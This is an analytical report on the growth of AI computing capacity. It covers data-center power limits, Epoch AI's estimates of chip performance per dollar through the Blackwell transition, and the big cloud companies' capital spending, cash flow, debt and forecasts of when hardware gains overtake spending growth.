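In the top ten supercomputers, power demand grew 2.0× a year. Performance per watt grew 1.34× a year, almost the same rate as performance per dollar, because the cost of hardware per watt hardly changed. Epoch AI also found that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat.

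A limit on power therefore also limits spending. Servers and networks cost $26 billion per GW, so a company that can't get another gigawatt has nowhere to install another $26 billion of hardware. If a site's power stopped growing and its owner kept replacing old chips with new ones, its compute would grow only about 1.34× a year. All of that growth would come from better hardware, but only because the owner had stopped expanding its purchases.

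So far, companies have found ways around the power limit. SpaceXAI installed natural gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi. Regulators provisionally allowed the company to run turbines for up to 12 months without a full permit, according to The Decoder's *SemiAnalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 946 MW of IT power in less than 16 months. Amazon and Meta have also been developing large gas plants next to their biggest data centers, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*.

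Record power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is about 2.3× a year, faster than the 2.0× that Pilz and colleagues had extrapolated. Record computing capacity grew 3.3× a year, which implies that performance per watt improved about 1.4× a year and that added power accounted for roughly 70% of the growth in capacity.

Planned construction would keep the largest sites ahead of the forecast through 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is the biggest project in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* and should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. With overheads, that is about 2.7 GW, more than the 2 GW that Pilz and colleagues expected for June 2028. Reaching 9 GW two years later would require power at the largest site to grow another 3.3-fold, or about 1.8× a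 year.

None of the largest projects in that ranking comes close to 9 GW. This is weak evidence that companies can't build a 9 GW site by 2030, since such a site wouldn't need to be under construction yet. But Colossus 2 shows only that a company can quickly assemble about 1.3 GW with gas turbines, which is about a seventh of 9 GW.

Pilz and colleagues expected developers to respond to power shortages by training across several sites, as Google and OpenAI had reportedly already done for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. Training runs could then keep growing after the largest single site stopped growing, as long as developers could find enough power and chips across all their sites.

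## Chip purchases from Hopper to Blackwell, 2023 to 2026

Even Colossus 2 holds only a small fraction of the world's AI chips, so worldwide sales better show what drives growth across the industry. Between 2023 and 2025, buyers switched completely from Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, to its Blackwell chips. Most of the growth in computing power came from higher spending in 2024 and from better hardware in 2025, though by the last quarter of 2025 spending was again the larger source.

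### How Epoch AI measures performance per dollar

Epoch AI tracks 24 types of chip for which it has estimates of both sales and prices. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of all the chips by what buyers paid for them:

- performance per dollar = total of (chips sold × performance of each) ÷ total of (chips sold × price of each)

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars.

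The average is weighted by spending, so even an excellent chip hardly affects it if few people buy it. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but it accounted for less than 3% of spending. Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much as an H100 and accounted for more than half.

A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated growth of 49% a year by fitting an exponential trend to the 12 quarters. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, so neither figure describes a typical year.

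The prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia reports its revenue but rarely the number of chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates an average price for each type of chip and divides revenue by it. The best evidence is for Hopper, because Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. For the GB200, Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000, based on analysts' estimates of what server racks cost.

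If Epoch AI's price for a chip is too high, its estimate of spending stays the same, but its estimates of chip numbers and performance per dollar are too low. Epoch AI's model implied that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million that Nvidia reported. Blackwell chips may have been cheaper than Epoch AI assumed, or more buyers may have chosen weaker versions.

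Price cuts also count as hardware improvement on this measure. An H100 delivered 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, although the chip had not changed. Epoch AI assumes the H100's price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 over that time, and the adjustment for inflation accounts for the rest of the gain.

### Spending led in 2024 and hardware led in 2025

Epoch AI reports that chips bought in 2024 had 23% better performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and that chips bought in 2025 were 91% better again. It doesn't publish each factor's share of growth, but the shares follow from adding up the quarterly spending in its table and applying the logarithm formula:

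| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, in 2025 dollars | $39 billion | $120 billion | $196 billion |
| Growth in spending | | 3.10× | 1.63× |
| Growth in performance per dollar | | 1.23× | 1.91× |
| Growth in computing power bought | | 3.81× | 3.11× |
| Hardware's share of growth | | 15% | 57% |

The crossover in 2025 needed both slower growth in spending and faster improvement in chips. If spending had tripled again, hardware would have supplied only 36% of the growth, even with the 91% gain in performance per dollar. If performance per dollar had again improved by only 23%, hardware's share would have been 30%, even with the slower growth in spending.

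Spending grew at a slower rate in 2025 mainly because it started from a much higher base. Buyers added about $81 billion to their annual spending in 2024 and $76 billion in 2025, but the 2025 increase came on top of a budget three times as large. So the lower growth rate is not evidence that buyers were running out of money.

The 23% gain in 2024 also did not come mostly from a new generation of chips, since Blackwell accounted for only 6% of that year's spending. The H100 and the related H200, which accounted for almost two thirds, delivered about 10% more performance per dollar than in 2023 because of the assumed price cut and inflation. Google also moved to better TPUs.

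### One generation or a lasting change

The annual figures hide how quickly hardware's lead came and went. The same calculation for each quarter gives:

| Quarter | Spending, in 2025 dollars | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Hardware's share of growth since the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | $32.4 billion | 0% | 1.03 | 24% |
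| Q4 2024 | $38.5 billion | 20% | 1.29 | 56% |
| Q1 2025 | $42.0 billion | 47% | 1.60 | 72% |
| Q2 2025 | $42.9 billion | 60% | 1.96 | 90% |
| Q3 2025 | $50.9 billion | 72% | 2.27 | 46% |
| Q4 2025 | $60.1 billion | 79% | 2.32 | 13% |

For three quarters, while buyers were switching to Blackwell, better hardware contributed more to the growth in purchased computing power than higher spending did. Buyers had almost finished switching by the end of 2025, when they spent only $0.6 billion on H100s and H200s in the fourth quarter, compared with $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024. Performance per dollar then improved by just 2% in a quarter, while spending rose 18%.

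The exact quarterly shares are less reliable than the pattern. Nvidia's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI divides sales among calendar quarters by assuming the company sold chips at a constant rate. But a timing error of a month or two would shift the peak, not remove it.

The pattern suggests that the 57% came from a single chip generation. From 2023 to 2025, the computing power bought each year grew almost twelvefold, and better hardware accounted for about 35% of that growth. For better hardware to keep contributing more than increased spending, new generations would have to arrive more often, bring larger gains or coincide with slower growth in spending.

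### How far the result depends on 4-bit arithmetic

Part of the gain in 2025 came from how Epoch AI rates the GB300. The rating reflects the chip's 4-bit speed, which is about 1.5 times that of the GB200, although the two chips are equally fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

If the GB300 had the same rating as the GB200, performance per dollar would have risen 66% in 2025 instead of 91%, and hardware's share of growth would have been 51% instead of 57%. Total growth would have been 2.7×, which matches Epoch AI's separate count of 2025 sales in 8-bit H100-equivalents. Performance per dollar would not have improved in the fourth quarter, because buyers were moving to a more expensive chip with the same 8-bit speed.

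Companies benefit from the 4-bit speed only when their models can run with such short numbers without losing too much accuracy. Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations for its H100-equivalents because it understands that companies now widely use that format to run models, and that the major developers also train with it. But the GB300 also has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the GB200, which neither rating includes, so treating the two chips as equal probably understates the improvement.

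Three other choices also affect the result for 2025:

- **Blackwell prices.** If Blackwell chips cost 15% less than Epoch AI assumed, which would reconcile its count with Nvidia's, hardware's share rises.
- **Google's and Amazon's chips.** Epoch AI values these near procurement cost, which makes them look cheap. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 tests whether a shift towards such chips created the crossover.
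- **The H20.** Nvidia sold this weakened chip in China until the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. It delivered less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar and took 10% of spending in 2024. When its sales collapsed, the worldwide average rose without any chip getting better.

| Calculation for 2025 | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Hardware's share |
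|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.63× | 1.91× | 57% |
| Blackwell chips 15% cheaper | 1.63× | 2.10× | 60% |
| Without TPU v6e and Trainium2 | 1.54× | 1.81× | 58% |
| Without the H20 | 1.75× | 1.83× | 52% |
| GB300 rated the same as GB200 | 1.63× | 1.66× | 51% |
| Without the H20, and GB300 rated the same as GB200 | 1.75× | 1.59× | 45% |

These numbers show at most that hardware and spending contributed roughly equally in 2025. That was still a large change from 2024, when spending contributed much more.

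### The same test with chip counts

The shift to better hardware was much stronger when measured by the number of chips. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, published in January 2026, allow this comparison for Nvidia and Google. The comparison excludes Amazon because Epoch AI later cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million.

In 2024, Nvidia and Google together shipped 2.61 times as many chips as in 2023, with 3.15 times as much total 8-bit computing power. The average chip was therefore about 1.2 times as fast. Better chips accounted for 16% of the growth in computing power, almost the same as the share in dollars.

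In the first nine months of 2025, AI chip shipments were 1.27 times those of the same months in 2024, while their total computing power was 3.09 times as high. Better chips accounted for 79% of the growth in computing power. The share is also 79% for Nvidia alone, so the result doesn't depend on Google replacing large numbers of small TPUs with fewer, faster ones.

Nvidia and Google shipped about 1.8 million chips in both the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, but the computing power in those shipments more than doubled, from 1.5 million to 3.2 million H100-equivalents.

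Counting dies instead of chips, as Huang does for Blackwell, raises the growth in units from 1.27× to 1.76× and lowers the hardware share from 79% to 50%. Much of the improvement per chip came from putting more silicon in each package, so buyers paid more per chip and factories had to produce more silicon. This helps a data center with limited room for servers more than it helps an industry with limited factory capacity.

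### Growth in 2026 before Rubin

Epoch AI's series for performance per dollar ends in 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete. Its figures for total computing power, updated in October 2026, extend past 2025 and are the source of the 2.5× yearly growth in additions. An earlier trend that started in 2022 gave 3.3× a year because it included the 2023 surge in H100 sales.

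Growth appeared to have slowed further, but the change was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggested that the apparent slowdown might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its financial quarter in July 2026, so the data still describe the Blackwell period.

A lull of this kind changes the balance between spending and hardware even if total growth stays the same. Suppose additions keep growing 2.5× a year. If performance per dollar grows only 6% a year, as it did from 2023 to mid-2024, spending has to grow about 2.4× a year and better hardware accounts for 6% of the growth. If performance per dollar doubles each year, spending has to grow 1.25× and better hardware accounts for 76%. With Rubin, hardware could again contribute more than spending for several quarters,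 much as it did with Blackwell, but it is too early to confirm this from sales data.

Google's chips show how much the relative contributions of more chips and better chips depend on the period. In its third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose 65% from the second quarter, which accounted for 72% of the growth in computing power, while better chips accounted for 28%.

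Over a full year, however, better chips supplied roughly nine tenths of the growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Google received 690,000 to 780,000 TPUs a quarter in the middle of 2025, nearly as many as in the 2026 quarter, but each quarter's chips were together equivalent to only 0.6 to 0.8 million H100s. The strong quarterly rise in shipments seems to have been mostly a recovery after Google switched from the small TPU v6e to the larger TPU v7.

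A TPU v7 is about 2.5 times as fast as a v6e in 8-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI estimates that it costs Google 2.9 times as much, at about $11,700 compared with $4,100. By that estimate, Google got around 13% less 8-bit computing power per dollar from the newer chip.

Broadcom's sales are consistent with TPU computing power having grown mainly through higher spending. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter, 3.2 times the figure a year earlier, while TPU computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3.2. The match is only rough because Broadcom's figure also includes networking chips and processors for other customers. The mix of TPUs was also changing again, as CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the next TPU, the 8i, during the quarter.

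### What peak speed leaves out

All these calculations compare chips by their theoretical maximum number of operations per second. Epoch AI considers this measure most accurate for training, where the speed of calculation is usually the limit. Inference, or running a finished model for users, often depends more on how quickly chips can move data.

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, which occupies 70 gigabytes, and suppose that one chip has to read all of them to produce a token for one user. The chip's memory bandwidth then sets the maximum speed, however fast the chip can calculate. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the memory and bandwidth:

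| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Maximum speed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 gigabytes | 3.35 terabytes | 48 tokens a second |
| H200 | 141 gigabytes | 4.8 terabytes | 69 tokens a second |
| B200 | 180 gigabytes | 8 terabytes | 114 tokens a second |

Epoch AI counts the H200 as one H100-equivalent, because the two chips have similar peak speeds. For this user, the H200 is 43% faster.

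In practice, a company serves many users at once, so reading the parameters once produces a token for each of them. But the chips must also store and read a separate record of each conversation, which takes up more memory and bandwidth as the conversation gets longer.

AI agents make this problem worse because they work through long tasks in many steps, and each step's results are added to the input for the next. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) cites data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents now account for most of the traffic on systems serving AI models. Its benchmark uses coding tasks with up to a million tokens of context. More than 95% of the input has already been processed in an earlier step, so the chips can reuse stored results, which saves a great deal of arithmetic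 but requires a lot of memory.

### Capacity to run agents

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to account for these differences. The index compares chips by operations per second, memory, and communication between chips. Li combined it with the sales data to calculate the 4.6× yearly growth in the capacity to run agents, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit computing power.

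Agent capacity grew 1.77 times as much as the number of H100-equivalents (4.6 ÷ 2.6). That extra factor is 37% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale, and it comes from improvements that a count of H100-equivalents leaves out. If higher spending accounted for 56% of the growth in 8-bit computing power, as Epoch AI's current trends imply, it accounted for only 35% of the growth in agent capacity, and better hardware would account for the other 65%. This split is only illustrative, because Epoch AI's trends describe new sales while Li's figures cover all the chips sold so far.

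Connections between chips probably explain more of the gap than each chip's memory bandwidth does. A B200 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100, slightly less than its advantage in 8-bit speed, so bandwidth can't explain most of the gap. A typical H100 server contains eight GPUs, while most Blackwell chips go into racks that link 72. A large model can be spread across the whole rack, so each chip reads a smaller part of it and has more memory left for users' conversations.

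Tests of complete systems have found much larger gains than the chips' specifications suggest. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a 20-fold gain on a benchmark of agent tasks, compared with about 2.5-fold in 8-bit speed. Koparkar, writing for Nvidia, puts Rubin's throughput per megawatt at up to 30 times that of the GB300 on coding tasks, with token costs 35 times lower. NVIDIA (2026) reported in November that Rubin led the agent tests in MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark.

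Nvidia measured the 30-fold figure itself in a favorable case, and the figure is for throughput per megawatt rather than performance per chip or per dollar. That makes it a poor guide to the growth rate of the hardware as a whole. Li's 4.6× is a better guide because it covers the chips that companies have bought, including older ones.

For training, the estimates based on peak speed remain the better guide, and they show that hardware was only briefly a larger source of growth than spending. For running agents, hardware may already be the larger source, because chips improved and not because companies bought fewer of them. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. As long as that is true, companies have a reason to keep raising their spending even when each new chip does far more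 work than the last.

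## The capital spending of the five largest cloud companies

Growth in spending on AI chips depends heavily on five buyers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. These companies, often called hyperscalers, run very large data centers and until recently paid for them mostly with cash from their own businesses. By the third quarter of 2026, four of the five were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

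### Spending overtakes cash flow

Epoch AI used the companies' filings to compare their cash capital spending with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment. The cash left after capital spending is free cash flow, which a company can save, pay out as dividends or use to buy back its shares.

From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the five companies' capital spending grew about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier puts that date between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal swings, such as Amazon's holiday sales, delays it by about a quarter.

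At those rates, capital spending grows 1.38 times as fast as operating cash flow (1.70 ÷ 1.23), so spending as a share of cash flow doubles in a little over two years. A company that spends half of its operating cash flow would therefore have about two years before it needed outside money. The five companies started from very different shares and grew at different rates, which is why Epoch AI's dates for them are years apart:

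| | Epoch AI's projected crossing | Capital spending, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (June to August) | Already crossed | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | $75.9 billion | −$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Alphabet | Q1 2027 | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | $45.2 billion, including finance leases | Positive |

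Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative three quarters earlier than projected, and Meta's four quarters earlier, but both had other demands on their cash besides capital spending. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter. Without that, Alphabet's operating cash flow would have covered its capital spending. Some of the $17.4 billion was probably AI spending too, since Alphabet now sells complete TPU systems and put $11 billion into inventory in nine months. Over those nine months, its capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by only about $5 billion.

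The figure for Meta's capital spending comes from EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), and the figure for its free cash flow comes from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the pressure on Meta's cash to billions of dollars in settlements as well as to AI.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) gives the Oracle figures. A year earlier, the company's capital spending was $8.5 billion and its free cash flow was −$0.4 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). Spending rose by $20 billion while free cash flow fell by only $5 billion, so operating cash flow must have almost tripled. Advance payments from customers may explain part of that increase.

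Amazon (2026) published its free cash flow only for the past 12 months, when operating cash flow averaged $42 billion a quarter. If its third-quarter operating cash flow matched that average, Amazon spent about $34 billion more than it generated. With Alphabet, Meta and Oracle included, the combined deficit would be about $50 billion. Microsoft would have needed that much free cash flow to offset it, but its operating profit was only $45.9 billion. Epoch AI's date for the group was therefore almost certainly right, or slightly late.

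### Borrowing, leasing and selling shares

A company whose free cash flow turns negative can keep raising its budget for a while. How long depends on how fast the gap widens. According to FactSet (2026), the five companies' plans for 2026 add up to almost $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments. Suppose spending and operating cash flow were both at $800 billion a year when they crossed, and both trends continued:

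| | Capital spending | Operating cash flow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the crossing | $800 billion | $800 billion | $0 |
| One year later | $1,360 billion | $984 billion | $376 billion |
| Two years later | $2,312 billion | $1,210 billion | $1,102 billion |

Lenders could probably cover the first gap. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays JPMorgan's forecast that large AI companies will raise $450 billion from investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. JPMorgan expects another $90 billion to $100 billion from riskier loans and securitized debt. The second gap is twice as large as all of this borrowing combined. Outside money can therefore delay a slowdown by a year or two, but it can't support 70% growth for much longer unless operating cash flow grows faster.

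Bonds have been the main source of outside funding so far. FactSet calculates that new debt covered 9% of the five companies' capital spending in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026, bringing their total debt to about $700 billion. Except at Oracle, total debt is still at most about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and the companies hold large cash reserves. Oracle is much closer to its borrowing limit. In July 2026, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above speculative grade, and the company's debt has since reached $125 billion.

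Alphabet also arranged in June 2026 to raise $84.75 billion by selling shares, although $40 billion of that was mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards. In the third quarter, it bought back no stock and sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, which together came to more than four times its cash deficit for the quarter.

Instead of paying to build a data center, a cloud company can sign a long-term lease with an outside owner, who builds it, often with money from private lenders. FactSet counts about $820 billion of lease commitments that don't yet appear as debts on the five companies' balance sheets. Oracle's lease commitments run for 15 to 19 years and total almost three times its planned capital spending for the fiscal year. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments extending beyond 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

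Companies also share the cost with partners. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) describes joint ventures and separate companies set up to own the assets, as well as guarantees that compensate the owner if equipment loses too much value. The guarantee keeps the purchase off the cloud company's books but leaves the company with much of the risk.

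Customers can also fund some of the capital spending. 龙 reports in *甲骨文电话会* that executives on Oracle's September earnings call said more than $30 billion of new AI contracts would require no additional capital from Oracle, because customers would pay in advance or bring their own hardware.

S&P Global Ratings expects negative free cash flow at all five companies and SpaceX in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. If that is right, the companies will need outside money for several years, and lenders and shareholders will have more say over how fast they can buy chips.

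### Why profits hold up better than cash

A company pays for a chip upfront but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use the chip. The yearly charge, called depreciation, reduces profit. Buying $100 billion of chips with a five-year life reduces cash by $100 billion immediately and profit by $20 billion a year for five years.

Profits therefore look strong as long as spending grows quickly, because most of the recent purchases have yet to reach the income statement. The effect is easy to calculate if all equipment has the same life and depreciation starts in the year of purchase:

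| Depreciation as a share of the year's capital spending | Five-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| While spending grows 70% a year | 45% | 64% |
| First year of flat spending | 63% | 86% |
| Second year of flat spending | 79% | 100% |
| Third year of flat spending | 92% | 100% |
| Fourth year of flat spending | 100% | 100% |

When spending stops growing, free cash flow starts to recover immediately, but depreciation keeps rising. If equipment is depreciated over five years, annual depreciation more than doubles before it levels off. The hardest years for profits could therefore come after companies have stopped raising their budgets.

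Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, or 16% of its capital spending. That is well below the 45% in the example, probably because buildings last much longer than chips and unfinished data centers don't depreciate. Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% while its operating cash flow fell 13%. Operating profit also rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion at Amazon and by 21% at Microsoft.

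Meta (2026) reported that its operating profit fell 37% in the third quarter, to $13 billion, as costs rose 68%. It was the exception among the five companies, all of which Epoch AI had observed were becoming more profitable.

These profits depend on how long the chips last. According to FactSet, companies assume their computing equipment will last five to six years. Investors such as Michael Burry argue that three to four years is more realistic, which would make depreciation much higher.

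Rental prices support the companies for now. Oracle said it had renewed or resold every GPU contract that expired in its latest quarter at 20% above the original price, and that most of those GPUs were at least four years old. It also reported that 97.9% of its GPUs were in use. FactSet also finds strong second-hand prices for older Nvidia chips, but thinks they partly reflect the current shortage of computing power.

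If performance per dollar improves 45% a year, a new chip offers 4.4 times as much computing power for the money as one sold four years earlier. Customers will pay a premium for the old chip only if they can't get enough new ones. Once supply catches up, rents for old chips could fall quickly, and faster hardware progress would make them fall further. The cloud companies' reported profits would therefore suffer most if better chips became the main source of growth in compute.

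Improvements in hardware make it cheap to replace old servers and processors. FactSet puts the companies' spending on this equipment at $380 billion in 2026. If hardware improves by 45% a year, about $60 billion would buy the same computing power five years later. Companies will have to spend more than that only if they want to expand. This weakens FactSet's argument that the growing share of short-lived equipment makes budgets harder to cut because companies will have to keep replacing it.

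### The case that revenue justifies the spending

The companies' cloud businesses are growing quickly:

| | Quarterly revenue | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Oracle cloud infrastructure | $7.4 billion | 121% |
| Total | $117 billion | 59% |

The Azure revenue comes from 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) and the Google Cloud figures from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Growth of 59% is not far below the 70% trend in capital spending. Operating profit also rose, tripling to $11.1 billion at Google Cloud and increasing from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion at AWS.

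Customers have also signed contracts for much more. The backlog, or contracted revenue not yet earned, was $677 billion at Microsoft, according to its *FY27 Q1* release, $664 billion at Oracle and $578 billion at AWS. These total about $1.9 trillion, or roughly four years of the four businesses' current cloud revenue.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.3 million a year, and that customers take up the capacity almost as quickly (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026 and "significantly" more in 2027, and also gives the AWS backlog and Amazon's capital spending for the quarter.

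### The case that it does not

The owners of those four cloud businesses spent about $201 billion on capital goods in the quarter, 1.7 times the businesses' revenue. Some of that money was spent outside the cloud businesses, on things such as Amazon's robots and satellites, and the assets will earn revenue for years. But the companies also have to pay for electricity, staff and interest out of the same revenue.

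The five companies' operating cash flow is not expected to catch up with their capital spending soon. The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026) cites Reuters figures in which yearly capital spending rises by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and operating cash flow rises by about $340 billion, or about $1.57 of extra spending for every extra dollar of cash flow.

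A backlog is also weaker evidence than revenue. Oracle expects to turn only about half of its backlog into revenue within three years, and has to build much of the capacity first. FactSet warns that the cloud companies depend heavily on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which need to raise money to pay for the computing power they have ordered. If either cut its plans, several backlogs would shrink at once.

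Meta has no established cloud business for selling its computing power, but the press reported in July 2026 that it planned to start one. FactSet took the plan as a sign that Meta wasn't using all the capacity it was building, and also that outside demand was strong, since Meta could expect to find buyers.

Investors have become less patient with negative cash flow. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on its third-quarter results, even though AWS had its fastest growth in nearly five years. Microsoft's shares rose by more than 2%. It was the only one of the five companies with positive free cash flow, and the only one whose capital spending grew by less than 50%.

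Demand is strong enough to make another large increase in capital spending likely in 2027. But it doesn't support 70% growth for several more years, because even cloud revenue, the part of these companies' income that AI helps most, is growing more slowly.

### When forecasters expect a slowdown

Forecasts from the second half of 2026 differ on 2027, but most show spending growing much more slowly by 2028. Under the crossover rule, spending remains the larger source of compute growth as long as it grows faster than 45% a year, which is the rate at which performance per dollar improves without adjusting for inflation.

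| Forecaster | Date and scope | Growth in spending | Growth in computing power bought | Hardware's share | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | October 14; nine US and Chinese cloud companies | 60% in 2027 | 2.3× | 44% | 2028 or later |
| Goldman Sachs | Reported November 27; hyperscalers | 50% in 2027 | 2.2× | 48% | 2028 or later |
| UBS | Reported July 17; hyperscalers | 25% in 2027 | 1.8× | 62% | 2027 |
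| | | 6% in 2028 | 1.5× | 86% | |
| Morgan Stanley | Reported November 27; cloud companies | 12% in 2028 | 1.6× | 77% | 2028 |
| JPMorgan | Reported November 27; all AI-related spending | Almost 100% in 2027 | 2.9× | 35% | 2028 |
| | | Quarterly spending nearly flat by early 2028 | 1.8× | 61% | |

EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports the TrendForce forecast, which covers Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent as well as the five US companies. The UBS figures come from a Reuters analysis that Read relays in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. 文 reports the other three.

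JPMorgan's forecast concerns quarterly spending. If spending doubles in 2027 by rising steadily each quarter, the last quarter will be about 27% above the year's average. The yearly total would then rise 27% in 2028 even if quarterly spending stayed at that level all year. That is why the table shows a hardware share of 61% for 2028 instead of almost 100%.

Two other forecasts are more pessimistic. Entext, a London research company, expects growth of about 25% in 2027, which puts the crossover in the same year as UBS's forecast does. Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall about 10% in 2028. The computing power that companies buy that year would grow only 1.3×, even with better chips.

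Longer forecasts point to the same years. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* puts the consensus for hyperscaler spending at about $1 trillion in 2026 and roughly $2 trillion in 2030. If spending grew 45% in both 2027 and 2028, it would pass $2 trillion two years earlier than the consensus forecast, so the consensus implies a crossover by 2028 at the latest.

The later date is more likely because UBS made its forecast before the companies' summer and autumn results, while TrendForce raised its figure for 2027 from 50% to 60% in October. In all these forecasts, better chips come to contribute more than higher spending because spending growth slows, so total growth falls. Under UBS's figures, for example, growth in the computing power bought each year drops to 1.5× in 2028, from the recent 2.5×.

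The result for 2027 also depends on how fast chips improve. Adjusted to current dollars, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar is about 1.32× to 1.62× a year. The top of that range is just high enough to bring the crossover forward to 2027 even in the TrendForce forecast.

Chip generations make a bigger difference. If Nvidia's Rubin chips doubled performance per dollar in 2027, as Blackwell did within about a year, hardware would supply 60% of the growth in compute under TrendForce's forecast. Total growth would be 3.2×, so the crossover would come from faster hardware improvement. If performance per dollar improved only 6%, as in the year and a half before Blackwell, spending would remain the larger source of growth even if it rose by Morgan Stanley's 12%.

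### Why capital spending is a rough guide to chip purchases

Chips have been taking a growing share of capital spending, while the share going to buildings and power equipment has shrunk. FactSet estimates that servers and processors made up about 43% of the total in 2022 and will make up about 60% in 2026.

In Microsoft's recent results, spending on short-lived assets, mainly processors, nearly doubled from a year earlier, while total capital spending rose only 30%. These assets' share of the total had grown from half to about 75%. By the crossover rule, the 30% figure alone would imply that better hardware was already the larger source of growth in Microsoft's computing power. Such a shift in spending can't continue for long, because the share can't exceed 100%, but it could keep chip purchases growing quickly for a year or two after total spending slows.

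Rising prices also distort the comparison. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise 92% in 2027, to nearly $920 billion, while shipments rise almost 36%. The average server would therefore cost about 41% more. Part of the increase pays for larger and faster systems, and part reflects more expensive components, especially memory.

The average server would have to become about twice as fast for performance per dollar to still improve by 45%. Better hardware would then account for about 70% of the growth measured by the number of servers, but only 36% measured in dollars. If servers improved less, more of the increase in spending would go toward higher prices, and companies could spend 60% more in 2027 without buying computing power any faster than before.

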